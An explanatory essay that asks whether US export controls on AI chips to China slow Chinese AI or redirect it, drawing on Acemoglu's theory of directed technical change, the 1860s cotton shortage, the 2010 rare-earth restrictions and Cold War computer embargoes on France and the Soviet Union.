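# Do compute restrictions redirect AI development rather than slow it?

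## What the question means and what economic theory predicts

Compute is the processing power used to develop and run artificial intelligence. It is measured in operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, and a machine's speed is measured in operations per second. A compute restriction is a rule that limits which AI chips, chipmaking tools or rented computing an actor can obtain. Export controls are the main kind. The most important are those the United States has used since October 2022 to try to keep the best AI chips out of China.

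Supporters of these controls expect them to hold Chinese AI back. Many critics expect Chinese developers who cannot buy chips to learn to need fewer of them, or to get them from a domestic maker, which would leave China on a different path but not much further behind. The supporters' prediction is mainly about the speed of development and the critics' is mainly about its direction, and it is easy to mistake evidence about speed for evidence about direction.

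### What compute is for

AI developers use compute for training, experiments and inference. Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, by processing huge amounts of data and adjusting the numbers after each batch. Before that, researchers experiment on smaller models to test designs, data mixtures and training recipes, most of which they discard. Inference, which means running the finished model, takes computation for every word of output, so the compute needed grows with the number of users and with how long the model works on each problem. A lab that loses half its chips can often still do one very large training run by letting it go on for longer, but it then has less compute for experiments and customers during the run. The effect of the shortage therefore depends on which uses the lab decides to cut.

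Governments restrict chips because the other ingredients of AI are harder to withhold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the standard reasons: compute is detectable (training needs large, power-hungry facilities), excludable (a licensing office can refuse a sale) and quantifiable (one can count operations). Methods, by contrast, can spread through papers and the people who know them. By Ansari's figures, the compute used to train leading systems has doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. At that pace, a developer that keeps its existing chips but adds no more falls behind frontier training compute by a factor of four in a year.

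### The US controls on China, 2022 to 2026

The U.S. government had been strengthening its semiconductor controls since 2018 (Sutter, 2025, *U.S. Export Controls and China*), but it did not start restricting advanced AI chips until 2022.

- **October 7, 2022.** The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, restricted China's access to high-end chips and to the equipment and know-how for making them. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, describes the revisions as "dramatic" in *Balancing the Ledger*.
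- **October 17, 2023.** The bureau tightened those rules substantially. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Export Controls* (2024), it issued them in a form that let it enforce them before the public had finished commenting, partly to stop buyers from stockpiling.
- **December 2, 2024.** The controls now also took in high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside an AI chip that feeds it data, and more kinds of chipmaking machine, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* sets out.
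- **2025.** In April the government began to require licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits. It reversed course in the summer. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in return for a payment to the US government, an arrangement that the Congressional Research Service examines in *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).
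- **January 15, 2026.** The H200 and comparable chips moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) sets out the terms of that last change. It covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 on the bureau's measure and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An exporter may ship to China at most half as many units of a product as it has shipped to customers in the United States. It must certify that these exports will not delay American orders, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips. The Chinese buyer must screen its own remote customers. A Chinese-headquartered company that wants the same chips for a data centre in a third country still faces a presumption of denial. Since November 2026, a further rule has extended licensing to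 data centres that rent such a company significant computing, as Morrison Foerster summarises in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For H200-class chips, the restriction has therefore changed from a near-ban to a cut in supply, the size of which depends on officials' decisions on individual applications.

CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes the earlier American restrictions as a cascade, first on chips, then on the tools for making chips, then on the components for making those tools. Each step closes a way around the one before it, so American officials already expected China to redirect its efforts and tried to block the alternatives in advance.

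### Direction and speed are separate

Slowing means that an actor reaches a given capability later than it would have without the restriction. Redirection means that the restriction changes the methods, hardware or research that the actor pursues. A restriction neither slows nor redirects a lab that smuggles in every chip it wanted at a tolerable price. If the lab trains the same models in the same way on fewer chips, the restriction only slows it. If it switches to an equally good design that needs fewer chips, the restriction only redirects it. If the new design makes up for only part of the lost compute, the restriction does both. Some people also make the stronger claim that the shortage makes a rival reach a capability sooner than it otherwise would have, which needs a separate argument.

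Both definitions compare what happened with what would have happened without the restrictions, which nobody can observe. If a Chinese model matches an American one seven months later, the gap does not measure slowing, because it might have been as wide or wider without the controls. A strong model from a restricted lab does not show that the controls failed, because without them the lab might have released a stronger model, or the same one earlier. Redirection is hard to identify for the same reason. Labs that can buy all the chips they can afford also look for more efficient methods, because compute is expensive for them too. An efficient method therefore counts as redirection only if the lab would have pursued it less, or not at all, without the restriction. Stockpiling also makes it harder to tell when a restriction starts to have an effect, because a lab can keep using chips it bought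 earlier for some time after the rule begins.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, proposes measuring delay as the time until an actor can use an adequate substitute for a specified capability. The paper is about AI models that developers withhold, but the reasoning also applies to chips. If an actor has several independent routes to a substitute, and each has a constant chance of succeeding per unit of time, the chances add up. Two routes that would each take two years on average take one year together, so closing one delays the actor by a year. If the remaining route takes ten weeks on average, closing the two-year route delays the actor by only about a week. The effect of a restriction thus depends mostly on which routes it leaves open. It also depends on the capability, since a substitute may be good enough for finding software vulnerabilities but useless for carrying out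 an intrusion without human help.

### From Hicks to directed technical change

The idea that scarcity steers invention goes back to the British economist John Hicks. He wrote in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that a change in the relative prices of inputs "is itself a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind" (quoted in Acemoglu, *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, 2010). He meant invention that uses less of whatever has become expensive. Economists call this induced innovation. Historians used it to explain why American manufacturers, whose workers were scarce and costly, mechanised faster than British ones.

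Hicks's remark doesn't explain why a scarce input's higher price should matter more to an inventor than the smaller number of units an invention could save. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, built a model around this question. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu 2002) calls the two forces the price effect and the market-size effect. The price effect draws invention towards scarce inputs, because what they produce sells for more. The market-size effect draws it towards abundant inputs, because more users will buy an invention that works with them. Which effect is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. At σ = 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Economists call inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

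Acemoglu (2024) derives the result step by step in *14.452 Economic Growth*, a set of lecture slides. The model economy has two inputs, each with its own kind of machine. Inventors pay to design whichever kind they expect to be more profitable, and they hold a permanent patent on each machine they design. For AI, let the first input be compute and the second be everything else, mainly skilled researchers. Let S be the supply of compute relative to the other input *within one economy* (it does not compare China's chips with America's). Let A be the level of compute-augmenting technology relative to technology that augments the other input. Compute-augmenting technology makes each operation more productive. The obvious example is gains in algorithmic efficiency, which let developers reach a given capability with less compute.

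The profit from a compute-augmenting invention, relative to the other kind, is the market-size term S multiplied by a price term. The price term falls as effective compute, A × S, becomes more plentiful, in proportion to (A × S)^(−1/σ). Multiplying the two gives

relative profit = constant × A^(−1/σ) × S^((σ−1)/σ).

Research money flows to whichever kind pays better. On the balanced growth path, the steady state in which both technologies advance at the same rate, the two must therefore pay equally, and relative profit is a fixed number. Solving for A yields

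A = constant × S^(σ−1).

If σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, and a fall in the relative supply of compute raises the relative level of compute-augmenting technology, as Hicks predicted. If σ equals 1, the supply of compute does not affect A. If σ is above 1, the prediction reverses, and a shortage of compute leads inventors to neglect compute-saving methods and improve the other input.

### A worked example

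If a restriction halves the supply of compute and leaves the other input unchanged, relative technology is multiplied by 0.5^(σ−1) and effective relative compute, A × S, by 0.5^σ.

| σ | Relative compute-augmenting technology | Effective relative compute | Return on research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (limiting case) | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
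| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Every figure is a multiple of its value before the restriction. At σ = 0.5, induced invention makes up a good part of the loss, so half the compute does the relative work of 71 percent. It makes up all of the loss at σ = 0 and none of it at σ = 1.

The third column measures effective compute relative to the other technology, so the ratio can recover while both stay lower than they would have been. That last result therefore doesn't predict that the restriction fails. The fourth column shows the loss, using Acemoglu's formula for the economy's growth rate, in which growth rises and falls with the return on research spending. It assumes that the two inputs start with equal weight in the formula. When compute halves, the return drops in every row, by a third at σ = 0 and by a quarter at σ = 2. The drop is largest at σ = 0, where redirection is complete, because a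 shortage of one input reduces the return more when the other cannot replace it. In this model, a restriction at low σ both redirects research strongly and slows growth.

Technology takes time to adjust, so effective compute first drops to 0.5 and only later climbs towards its new steady state of 0.71. During the climb, all research spending goes to compute-augmenting inventions, so researchers give up the work they would otherwise have done on the other kind.

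Acemoglu also considers a version in which past work on one kind of technology makes further work of that kind easier, which strengthens the redirection. The exponent σ−1 becomes (σ−1)/(1−δσ), where δ measures the strength of this effect. When σ and δ are both 0.5, relative compute-augmenting technology rises by 59 percent instead of 41 percent, and effective compute recovers to 0.79 of its original level.

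### Which inputs, and what the model holds fixed

σ is defined for a pair of inputs, and a chip restriction affects more than one pair. Compute and researchers may well be complements, though early estimates of σ for AI research fall on both sides of 1. Foreign and domestic chips do similar jobs, so their σ is probably well above 1. The market-size effect then dominates, and when foreign chips become scarce, invention shifts towards improving the domestic chips that developers still have. Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, applied the model to a similar pair, American and Indian cotton in the 1860s, and the rare-earth shortage of 2010 raises similar questions. Scarcity redirects research in both cases, so the responses look alike from outside, but research on complements gets more out of the scarce input, while research on substitutes replaces it. A country can do both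 at once. Acemoglu proves that at any σ except 1, the induced change in technology lowers the relative demand for the input that became scarce.

The figures in the table rest on several simplifications, which do not all bias them in the same direction. In the model, inventors fund research out of general output. AI researchers also need compute to run experiments, so a chip shortage makes it more expensive to find compute-saving methods. On that count, 0.71 is too optimistic. The model also assumes a closed economy, whereas real developers can get some compute-saving methods from foreign papers and models, which biases the figure in the opposite direction. The formula takes the supply of compute after the shock as given, although real developers add to it by smuggling, renting and building. It also assumes that compute-saving ideas stay as easy to find, and it includes only profit-seeking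 inventors, with no government funding a chosen technology regardless of its earnings.

### Why necessity need not speed invention

The growth formula suggests that a shortage can redirect research without speeding it up. Acemoglu later studied the pace of technology directly. In the working-paper version of *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, Acemoglu (2009) explains that the results on direction don't settle the question of pace, because the technologies that a shortage induces can be more or less advanced than the old ones.

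An input's marginal product is the extra output from one more unit of it. Acemoglu's 2010 paper shows that scarcity of an input encourages technological advances if they lower that input's marginal product, and discourages them if they raise it. Acemoglu states the theorem for labour, but adds that "mathematically there is nothing special about labor".

A chip shortage reliably increases the incentive to invent ways of replacing chips, but it does not always increase the incentive to get more out of each chip. Suppose a training recipe gets 10 percent more out of every chip. It is worth 100 extra chips to a lab with 1,000 chips, but only 50 to a lab with 500. The recipe costs the same to discover for both labs, so if they value each chip equally, the smaller lab has less reason to look for it. Now suppose a carefully chosen data set makes 300 chips' worth of training unnecessary. It saves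 both labs the same number of chips, but chips are more expensive where they are scarce, so the smaller lab has more reason to want it.

Scarcity can still favour the first kind if it raises the value of a chip by more than it cuts the number of chips. Acemoglu works out when this happens for the standard production function with a constant σ. In the simplest version, where doubling both inputs doubles output, compute's share of total costs must be smaller than 1−σ. That share must be less than half at σ = 0.5 and less than a fifth at σ = 0.8, and the condition can never hold at σ = 1 or above. So a σ below 1 is enough for scarcity to redirect research towards saving compute, but not always enough for scarcity to speed it up. The second condition is hard for AI developers to meet because chips are among their largest expenses.

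The condition also gets harder to meet as the restriction tightens, because when σ is below 1, an input that becomes scarcer takes a larger share of costs. If σ is 0.5 and compute makes up 40 percent of costs, the condition holds. Halving the compute, with methods unchanged, raises its share to about 57 percent, and the condition no longer holds. A shortage might therefore stimulate better methods if it is mild but discourage them if it is severe.

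Acemoglu shows that other common assumptions about production give different answers. Under the Cobb-Douglas function, which is widely used in macroeconomics, better technology always raises the marginal product of labour, so labour scarcity always discourages technological advance. Most models of long-run growth share this property. The main exceptions are models in which machines take over workers' tasks. In these, technology tends to lower the marginal product of labour, so scarcity tends to encourage advance. This may be why industrial history seems to support the proverb about necessity so well. The spinning jenny and the water frame replaced labour, and they spread quickly in high-wage Britain but slowly in France and India, where labour was cheap. Acemoglu allows that scarcity may have spurred invention then but may no longer do so in today's industrial economies.

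Even for technologies of the right kind, the proverb doesn't explain why firms would wait for a shortage to adopt a better method that they could have found earlier and that would have paid for itself. Acemoglu shows that firms in a perfectly competitive economy have already chosen the technology that yields the most net output, so a small change forced by scarcity cannot be an improvement at the old levels of supply. A shortage can produce a real advance only if something was already holding research below its best level. In Acemoglu's models, the cause is either knowledge that spills over to other firms, for which the inventor earns nothing, or the monopoly pricing of inventions. Anyone who argues that chip controls have made Chinese AI stronger than it would have been needs a similar explanation, for instance that labs with plentiful chips had been neglecting efficiency research whose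 benefits would have gone largely to their competitors.

Technology can also improve while output falls. In one of Acemoglu's examples, a minimum wage raises pay from 4 to 5 and cuts employment almost by half, from 1/64 to 1/125 of a unit, while the index of technology rises from 0.75 to 0.80. This is induced innovation of the kind Hicks described, but Acemoglu points out that, in general, the loss of the input can outweigh the gain in technology and lower total output. Similarly, a country under chip restrictions may develop better methods than it otherwise would have and still have weaker AI, because it has so much less compute to use them on.

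## Cotton in the 1860s and rare earths in 2010

Economists have closely measured two cases in which manufacturers suddenly ran short of an input. British cotton mills lost most of their American cotton after 1861 and had to spin Indian cotton, which was a poor substitute. From 2010, manufacturers outside China had to pay many times the old price for rare earths, which had no substitute in many products. Inventors responded to both shortages within a few years, but they took different approaches and made up for the loss to different degrees.

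### Why Indian cotton was hard to spin

Britain could not grow cotton, and in 1860 the United States supplied 77 percent of its imports, India 17 percent, and Brazil and Egypt about 3 percent each. Cotton manufacturing employed 456,646 people in England and Wales, almost a tenth of all manufacturing workers. When the American Civil War began in April 1861, the Union navy blockaded the Southern ports. India's share of British imports rose to 34 percent in 1861 and 74 percent in 1862. India, Brazil and Egypt all shipped more cotton, but not enough to replace what the South had sent.

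The mills were also poorly equipped for Indian cotton, as Hanlon describes. Its seeds were unusually small and clung to the fibre. Indian workers removed them with the churka, a cheap hand-cranked device that often left seeds behind, while the American saw gin cut the fibres short. The plants were leafier than American ones, so pickers gathered more rubbish with the cotton, and middlemen added dirt and salt water to make it heavier. Exporters pressed the bales hard for the long voyage, which made the cotton difficult to pull apart on arrival. The fibres were also naturally shorter than American ones, so mills had to avoid damaging them.

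Three types of machine dealt with these problems. Gins separated the seeds from the fibre. Openers and scutchers beat the compressed cotton loose and knocked out dirt. Carding machines then separated the fibres and cleaned them thoroughly. Engineers had designed all three for American cotton, and they worked well on it.

### Where the patents went

Hanlon counted British patents from 1855 to 1876 in 22 categories of machinery for preparing and spinning fibre. Before the war, the three types that mattered most for Indian cotton made up about 4 to 6 percent of the patents. During the war, their share rose above 15 percent, peaking in 1863, then fell back to 6 percent by 1867. Compared with the other 19 categories, patenting in these three roughly tripled. As a check, Hanlon repeated the calculation for all 1,540 possible sets of three categories, and almost none showed such a large rise. Patents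 for weaving machines, and for technology outside textiles, did not increase.

The extra patents included ones their owners considered valuable. Owners had to pay £50 after three years to keep a patent in force, a large sum at the time, and fewer than one in five did. Among patents whose owners paid, the wartime increase was nearly fourfold, larger than the increase in patents overall.

Carding patents rose first, because mills could fit the new parts to machines they already had. Dobson & Barlow, a large machine maker in Bolton, took 53 orders during the war to alter at least 1,085 carding machines. Its surviving order books for the five months before the war record no such orders. Gins took longer, and patents for them peaked in 1863 and 1864. British firms had little experience with gins, because American growers used American-made ones. Dobson & Barlow seems to have made none before the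 war, but it then went through four designs in four years. The mills therefore had modified machines within about a year and entirely new ones within two or three.

### Less waste and a recovering price

The new machines seem to have worked. In 1870, the Liverpool merchant William Forwood published figures on how much raw cotton British mills lost as dirt or damaged fibre while turning it into yarn. From these figures, Hanlon estimates that mills wasted 22 percent of Indian cotton in 1862, compared with 9.6 percent of other cotton. In 1866 to 1868, they wasted between 15.5 and 17.9 percent of Indian cotton, a reduction of 19 to 30 percent from the 1862 rate, while the rate for other cotton stayed near 10 percent. The estimate assumes that Indian cotton caused the whole increase in waste between 1860 and 1862.

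Cotton prices also suggest that demand for Indian cotton had shifted. As Indian cotton became more plentiful relative to American cotton, its relative price should have fallen, and at first it did. The ratio of Indian to American prices reached its lowest point of the period in early 1862. It began to recover that October, returned to its pre-war level in 1863 and stayed at or above that level until 1874, even though Indian cotton remained far more abundant than before the war.

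Hanlon used Brazilian and Egyptian cotton as controls. They too became more plentiful relative to American cotton, but Britain bought too little of them for inventors to design machines for them. Their prices relative to American cotton mostly stayed low while they were abundant. Only Indian cotton's relative price recovered, as one would expect if better machines had made it more valuable to the mills. In Acemoglu's model, a relative price can rise like this only if σ is above 2, meaning that the inputs are very close substitutes. An earlier estimate put σ for American and Indian cotton at 1.96, and Hanlon's rough estimates are above 5.5.

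The price began to recover before the best gins existed, so something else may have caused the recovery. Hanlon replies that carding and opening machines had already improved by then, and that merchants could store cotton for up to a year and so had reason to pay for improvements they expected. It is harder to rule out that machine makers may have improved their designs simply by making more machines for Indian cotton, without first calculating that research on it would be profitable. The shortage would still have redirected the industry, but through manufacturing practice. This matters for forecasting because such learning requires customers who keep buying the inferior product while it improves.

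### The mills still lost up to half their output

Meanwhile, output in the British cotton industry fell by as much as 50 percent, and hundreds of thousands of mill workers lost their jobs or worked reduced hours. The shortage redirected the industry and held it back at the same time.

The waste figures help to explain why invention could not rescue production. Cutting waste from 22 percent to between 15.5 and 17.9 percent gives a mill about 5 to 8 percent more yarn from each pound of Indian cotton. That gain was useful, and there were other benefits, such as faster ginning, but it could not make up for a severe shortage of cotton. Output recovered almost immediately after the war, when total cotton imports recovered. American supplies stayed low through 1870, so Indian cotton, and probably the machines built for it, contributed to the recovery. India sent about 1.87 million bales in 1866,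 compared with 680,500 in 1857.

### What China restricted in 2010

Rare earths are 17 chemically similar metals used in magnets, catalysts, batteries and lasers. Most products that use them need very little but would work worse, or not at all, with substitutes. China mined 98 percent of the world's supply in 2009.

People usually remember the 2010 episode as an embargo on Japan, but China had already cut its rare earth export quota for the second half of the year by 72 percent in July. In September, Japan detained a Chinese fishing captain after a collision near disputed islands, and shipments to Japan stopped, although Beijing never announced a ban. Some commentators argue from trade statistics that there was no real embargo. Wang, Cook and Teixeira reply in *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions* that the statistics mix valuable heavy elements with common ones and may hide material that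 Japan bought from elsewhere at short notice. In a Japanese government survey that September, all 31 firms that dealt in rare earths reported obstacles to exports.

According to Ifri's *Rare Earths and the East China Sea* (2012), a commentary from a French foreign-policy institute, the stoppage lasted nearly two months. China removed the quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization. The prices of terbium and europium rose about tenfold, and the price of cerium rose 45-fold. Prices peaked in 2011 and then fell gradually, so manufacturers had several years of high prices to respond to.

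### How exposed industries responded

In the working paper *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (2025, revised March 2026), Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues compared industries that depended heavily on rare earths with industries that did not, before and after 2010. To score each industry's exposure, they multiplied the amount it needed of each of five elements, including what its suppliers used, by an index of how hard that element was to replace, then added up the results. The index runs from 0 for an element with perfect substitutes to 100 for one with none. Dysprosium, which is used in the magnets of electric motors, is among the hardest to replace.

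To track invention, they collected about 30,000 patents worldwide that mention rare earths or related technologies. They used OpenAI's GPT-4, a language model, to classify each patent from its title and abstract by which industry would use the invention and whether it used rare earths more efficiently or helped to replace them. About 60 percent were classified as doing one or the other, according to slides by Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2026) for a talk with the same title. These include a General Motors patent on a way of coating magnet powder that uses less dysprosium and a Toyota patent on an exhaust catalyst without cerium. The classification was generous, however, since it also included a patent on golf-ball rubber made with a neodymium catalyst.

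Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average produced 7.4 percent more of these patents after 2010. Relative to less exposed industries in the same country, its exports grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster than expected from the pre-2010 pattern. Over nine years, that made its exports about 3 percent larger. Alfaro and colleagues found the strongest effect on exports in Japan and could not distinguish the effect from zero in the United States.

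Patents and exports did not rise significantly among exposed industries within China, where rare earths stayed cheap. The Chinese patent estimate is too imprecise to prove much by itself, but in a direct comparison of each industry with its Chinese counterpart, patenting still grew faster outside China.

Exposed industries might have been growing anyway, because electric cars and wind turbines need rare-earth magnets. Alfaro and colleagues control for subsidies, demand and each industry's overall patenting. They also point out that the surge in rare-earth patents disappeared after 2015, when China lifted its quotas. A lasting boom in green technology would not have ended then. The timing supports their explanation, though the controls may have missed some growth in demand.

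Their comparison measures the difference between more and less exposed industries. As they note, that difference can be positive even if the restrictions hurt all of them, so it can't show that any industry was better off than it would have been with cheap rare earths. They had to build a model to estimate the total effect.

### With and without new technology

The model represents China's restrictions as an export tax that triples the price of rare earths abroad. In the short-run version, technology is fixed, and production costs outside China rise most in the industries that need rare earths most. Those industries shrink relative to others outside China and expand within it. In the long-run version, inventors can work on making either rare earths or labour more productive. If the two are complements, the high price leads more inventors to work on rare earths, and the industries that need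 them most expand relative to others outside China.

Here are the changes that Alfaro and colleagues calculate for the two versions, compared with a world without the tax:

| | Technology fixed | Technology adapts |
|---|---|---|
| GDP outside China | −0.041% to −0.076% | −0.013% to −0.029% |
| GDP in China | about +0.15% | +0.056% |
| Consumption in Europe | −0.076% | −0.021% |
| Consumption in Japan | −0.047% | −0.012% |
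| Consumption in the United States | −0.039% | −0.009% |
| Consumption in China | +0.120% | +0.030% |

New technology removes about two thirds of the GDP loss outside China and a similar share of China's gain. Alfaro and colleagues describe the damage as "mitigated almost entirely", which is a little strong. With or without the new technology, the restricted countries lose something and China gains. The exposed industries do well mainly by comparison with others, because their share of world revenue falls less than that of industries such as textiles.

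The long-run result also depends on how strongly inventors respond. Alfaro and colleagues set this strength so that the model reproduces the rise in patents they had measured, so the model is not an independent test of that rise. To match it, they had to assume that rare-earth inventions partly hinder one another, perhaps because they draw on the same scarce researchers. Without such an assumption, the response would be weaker. Their estimates of σ between rare earths and labour are below 1 in 8 of the 12 manufacturing industries, though often only slightly: 0.77 for transport equipment, 0.93 for computers and electronics and 0.99 for machinery.

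Invention was only one way to adapt. Gholz and Hughes (2021), in *Market structure and economic sanctions*, use the same episode to argue that estimates of a sanction's cost to its target are unreliable if they ignore how the market adjusts. In this case, mines outside China took years to deliver and produced less than planned. California's Mountain Pass mine reopened but soon closed again because its owner went bankrupt.

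### Improving the substitute or saving the scarce input

In the 1860s, machine makers worked on Indian cotton, which was still available. Their inventions made it more useful but did almost nothing for American cotton, judging by the waste from non-Indian cotton, which barely changed. After 2010, engineers worked instead on rare earths, the input that had become expensive. Many of their inventions got the same performance from smaller amounts. Others used no rare earths at all, which Alfaro and colleagues count as an extreme form of saving.

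A machine adapted to Indian cotton is worth less to a mill once the mill can buy American cotton again, and India's share of British imports had fallen back to its pre-war level by the late 1870s. By contrast, a magnet that needs less dysprosium still saves money when dysprosium is cheap, though less than when it is expensive.

China's domestic AI chips are like Indian cotton, and training methods that use less compute are like the magnets that use less dysprosium. If Nvidia's best chips became freely available in China, domestic chips would probably lose customers, but efficient training methods would usually still be worth using on the imported chips.

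### What carries over to AI chips

In their 2026 slides, Alfaro and colleagues conclude that sanctions on critical inputs "may backfire" and give American limits on AI chips as the example. *When supply shocks to essential inputs spur innovation*, a column for a general audience by Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, cites Nvidia executives who argue that the controls have spurred Chinese innovation and may increase China's abilities in AI. Nvidia sells the restricted chips, so it has a commercial reason to say this. The rare-earth evidence supports the claim that a restriction can redirect invention abroad, but it gives much less support to the claim that the target ends up stronger, because the restricted countries lose even in the model with new technology.

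The main difference between chips and rare earths is their share of costs. Making $1,000 worth of car parts takes about 41 cents' worth of rare earths, and even storage batteries, the most dependent industry, need only about $7 worth. If the price triples, as in the model, and nobody adapts, car parts become less than a tenth of a percent more expensive to make. Manufacturers could pay the higher price and stay in business while their engineers looked for something better. If compute makes up 40 percent of an AI developer's costs, the same tripling raises its total costs by 80 percent. In this respect, chips are more like cotton in the 1860s, when mills stood idle even as they innovated. Rare earths' small share of costs also easily meets Acemoglu's condition for scarcity to speed up invention, which is that the scarce input's share must be below 1−σ. For transport equipment that limit is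 23 percent, and rare earths are a fraction of 1 percent of costs.

How people respond to a restriction also depends on how long they expect it to last, because research takes time to produce results. British machine makers invested partly because many people thought the South would never grow as much cotton without slavery. In August 1862, *The Economist* wrote that the South's production might be smaller and costlier "perhaps for ever" (quoted in Hanlon). The American chip controls have already lasted about four years, so Chinese developers have had time to respond and reason to expect the controls to continue. But the US government has also loosened the rules, most recently for the H200, and both historical surges in patenting faded when supply recovered.

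Surprisingly, the research faded after 2015. Buyers had just learned that China was willing to cut them off, but that does not seem to have kept the research going once prices fell. The world's use of rare earths had roughly doubled by 2025. In April of that year, China imposed new restrictions on six of the elements and on rare-earth magnets. Global Trade Alert, which monitors trade policy, found that shipments recovered after a truce agreed at Busan, and that exports of dysprosium rose almost fivefold. The inventions of the 2010s had reduced the damage from one restriction, but fifteen years later the world still depended on Chinese supply. An American policy that alternates between tight and loose restrictions might similarly weaken China's search for alternatives without ending it, though the Chinese government can keep paying for that search when private firms lose interest.

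It also matters whether the side that controls the input keeps inventing. Chinese manufacturers had cheap rare earths and little reason to economise, so firms abroad could gain on them by learning to use less. American AI companies have far more compute than their Chinese rivals, but they are still short of it and search for efficient methods too. Alfaro and colleagues simulate a similar case by cutting the world's supply of rare earths by 20 percent instead of taxing exports. Prices rise everywhere, including in China, inventors in every country look for ways to use less, and the exposed industries outside China no longer gain on the others. They also assume that inventions stay in the country that makes them. AI methods cross borders more easily, so an American company with many more chips can soon use a compute-saving idea from a Chinese lab. Something similar may have happened with cotton.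 British firms sold textile machines all over the world, and Hanlon suggests that mills in Japan, China, continental Europe and India may have benefited most from the wartime designs.

Finally, in both historical cases the side that lost its supply had most of the relevant engineers. Britain's textile-machine makers supplied mills around the world, and Japanese, European and American companies were among the leading makers of cars and electronics. Research in both cases also needed very little of the scarce material: a designer could test a new gin on a few bales, and a laboratory could develop a magnet with a few kilograms of dysprosium. Chinese AI researchers are strong enough to find better training methods, but their experiments use up compute, which is the scarce input. In chipmaking, China started well behind the leaders, and the United States restricts the machines it would need to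 catch up, whereas British mills were free to build any gin they could design.

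## Computers withheld from France and the Soviet Union

In the 1960s the United States refused to license its most powerful computers for the French nuclear weapons programme. It also worked with its allies for more than four decades during the Cold War to keep advanced computers from the Soviet Union. France tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968 anyway, while Soviet computing fell further behind. The embargo was probably not the main cause of the outcome in either country, although it looks as if a weak embargo failed and a strong one worked.

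### France: a narrow refusal

American officials wanted to slow France's nuclear weapons programme. In April 1964 the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* directed agencies to withhold help that would advance an independent nuclear force by "significantly affecting timing, quality or costs". That year IBM and Control Data Corporation announced a new generation of very large scientific computers, and the French Atomic Energy Commission, which ran both civil and military nuclear research, wanted to buy them. Secretary of State Dean Rusk was undecided. He wrote in *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant* that the issue was largely whether blocking two computer sales would inhibit the French programme enough to justify interfering with trade.

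Washington refused a licence in May 1965, according to the chronology in historian Pierre Mounier-Kuhn's *Les supercalculateurs* (2013). In October 1966 the two governments reached a compromise that let the Commission's civil side buy American machines but kept the embargo on its weapons division. The civil side acquired a Control Data 6600 in October 1967 and an IBM 360/91 in 1968. Large computers were plentiful elsewhere in France, which had 148 by 1969, more than any other country except the United States.

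### The Plan Calcul

France responded in 1966 with the Plan Calcul, a programme to build a national computer industry. The economist Barry Eichengreen, in *Will US Export Restrictions Work?*, puts the planned investment at more than one billion francs over five years, about €1.5 billion in today's money. The state was to provide half as research subsidies, and companies were to provide the other half, helped by cheap loans. The government also merged two French firms into a national champion, the Compagnie internationale pour l'informatique (CII). It excluded Machines Bull, the French firm with the most expertise, because the American company General Electric had bought it in 1964.

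That takeover had also alarmed French politicians, so the embargo was only one reason for the plan. The plan also did little to replace the computers that the US government had refused to sell. It aimed to produce a mid-range line of business machines, and Mounier-Kuhn calls the project for a large computer, the P4, very vague. CII's Iris 80 was comparable to an IBM 360/60 and much less powerful than the 360/91 that the Commission bought. Another CII computer, the 10070, was of American origin, according to the French heritage programme PATSTEC.

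Officials had hoped to create an ordinary commercial industry. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a history based on the programme's archives, describes how the state instead became the industry's funder, entrepreneur and client. Eichengreen argues that the plan failed because government contracts sheltered CII from competition with IBM. The embargo had helped to redirect public money into French computers, but not the kind that the weapons designers had wanted.

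### Did the embargo delay the French bomb?

France tested its hydrogen bomb on August 24, 1968. Eichengreen argues that neither the embargo nor the Plan Calcul had much effect on the outcome, and that the controls "only briefly delayed" the bomb. American companies lobbied for exemptions and got them. Information flowed freely between IBM's plants in the United States and France, and French scientists had access to it. When the French could not get the latest computers, they used slightly older ones.

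The older machines seem to have mattered most. Pierre Billaud directed the weapons design centre at Limeil, near Paris, from 1962 to 1966. In Billaud and Journé's *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (2008), he recalls that his team had powerful American computers and ran many of its simulations on an IBM Stretch, a model from the start of the decade. The team found the key to a workable design in April 1967, six months before the first exempted computer arrived on the Commission's civil side, so neither the exemption nor CII, which was only a few months old, can explain the breakthrough.

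France took eight and a half years to get from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb, compared with a little over seven for the United States, less than five for Britain, four for the Soviet Union and less than three for China. Billaud and Journé trace the delay to politics and a missing idea, although the dates alone might suggest that the embargo had worked. The defence ministry refused to fund hydrogen bomb research, and President de Gaulle made it a priority only when he realised that China would probably get there first. In January 1966 he demanded a test by 1968, and the scientists had their solution 15 months later.

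Computing caused one dispute. In June 1965, a month after the American refusal, the head of Limeil's fusion branch asked for all the centre's available computing power to write a new simulation program. Billaud refused because other projects needed the machines and because he thought the team needed a concept rather than a better program. He was probably right about the concept, but he was also defending his own decision, and he lost his post the following year. The decisive idea came partly from a puzzling result that an engineer noticed in a simulation's output, so the team might have found it sooner with more computing. Still, there is little evidence that the embargo caused any delay.

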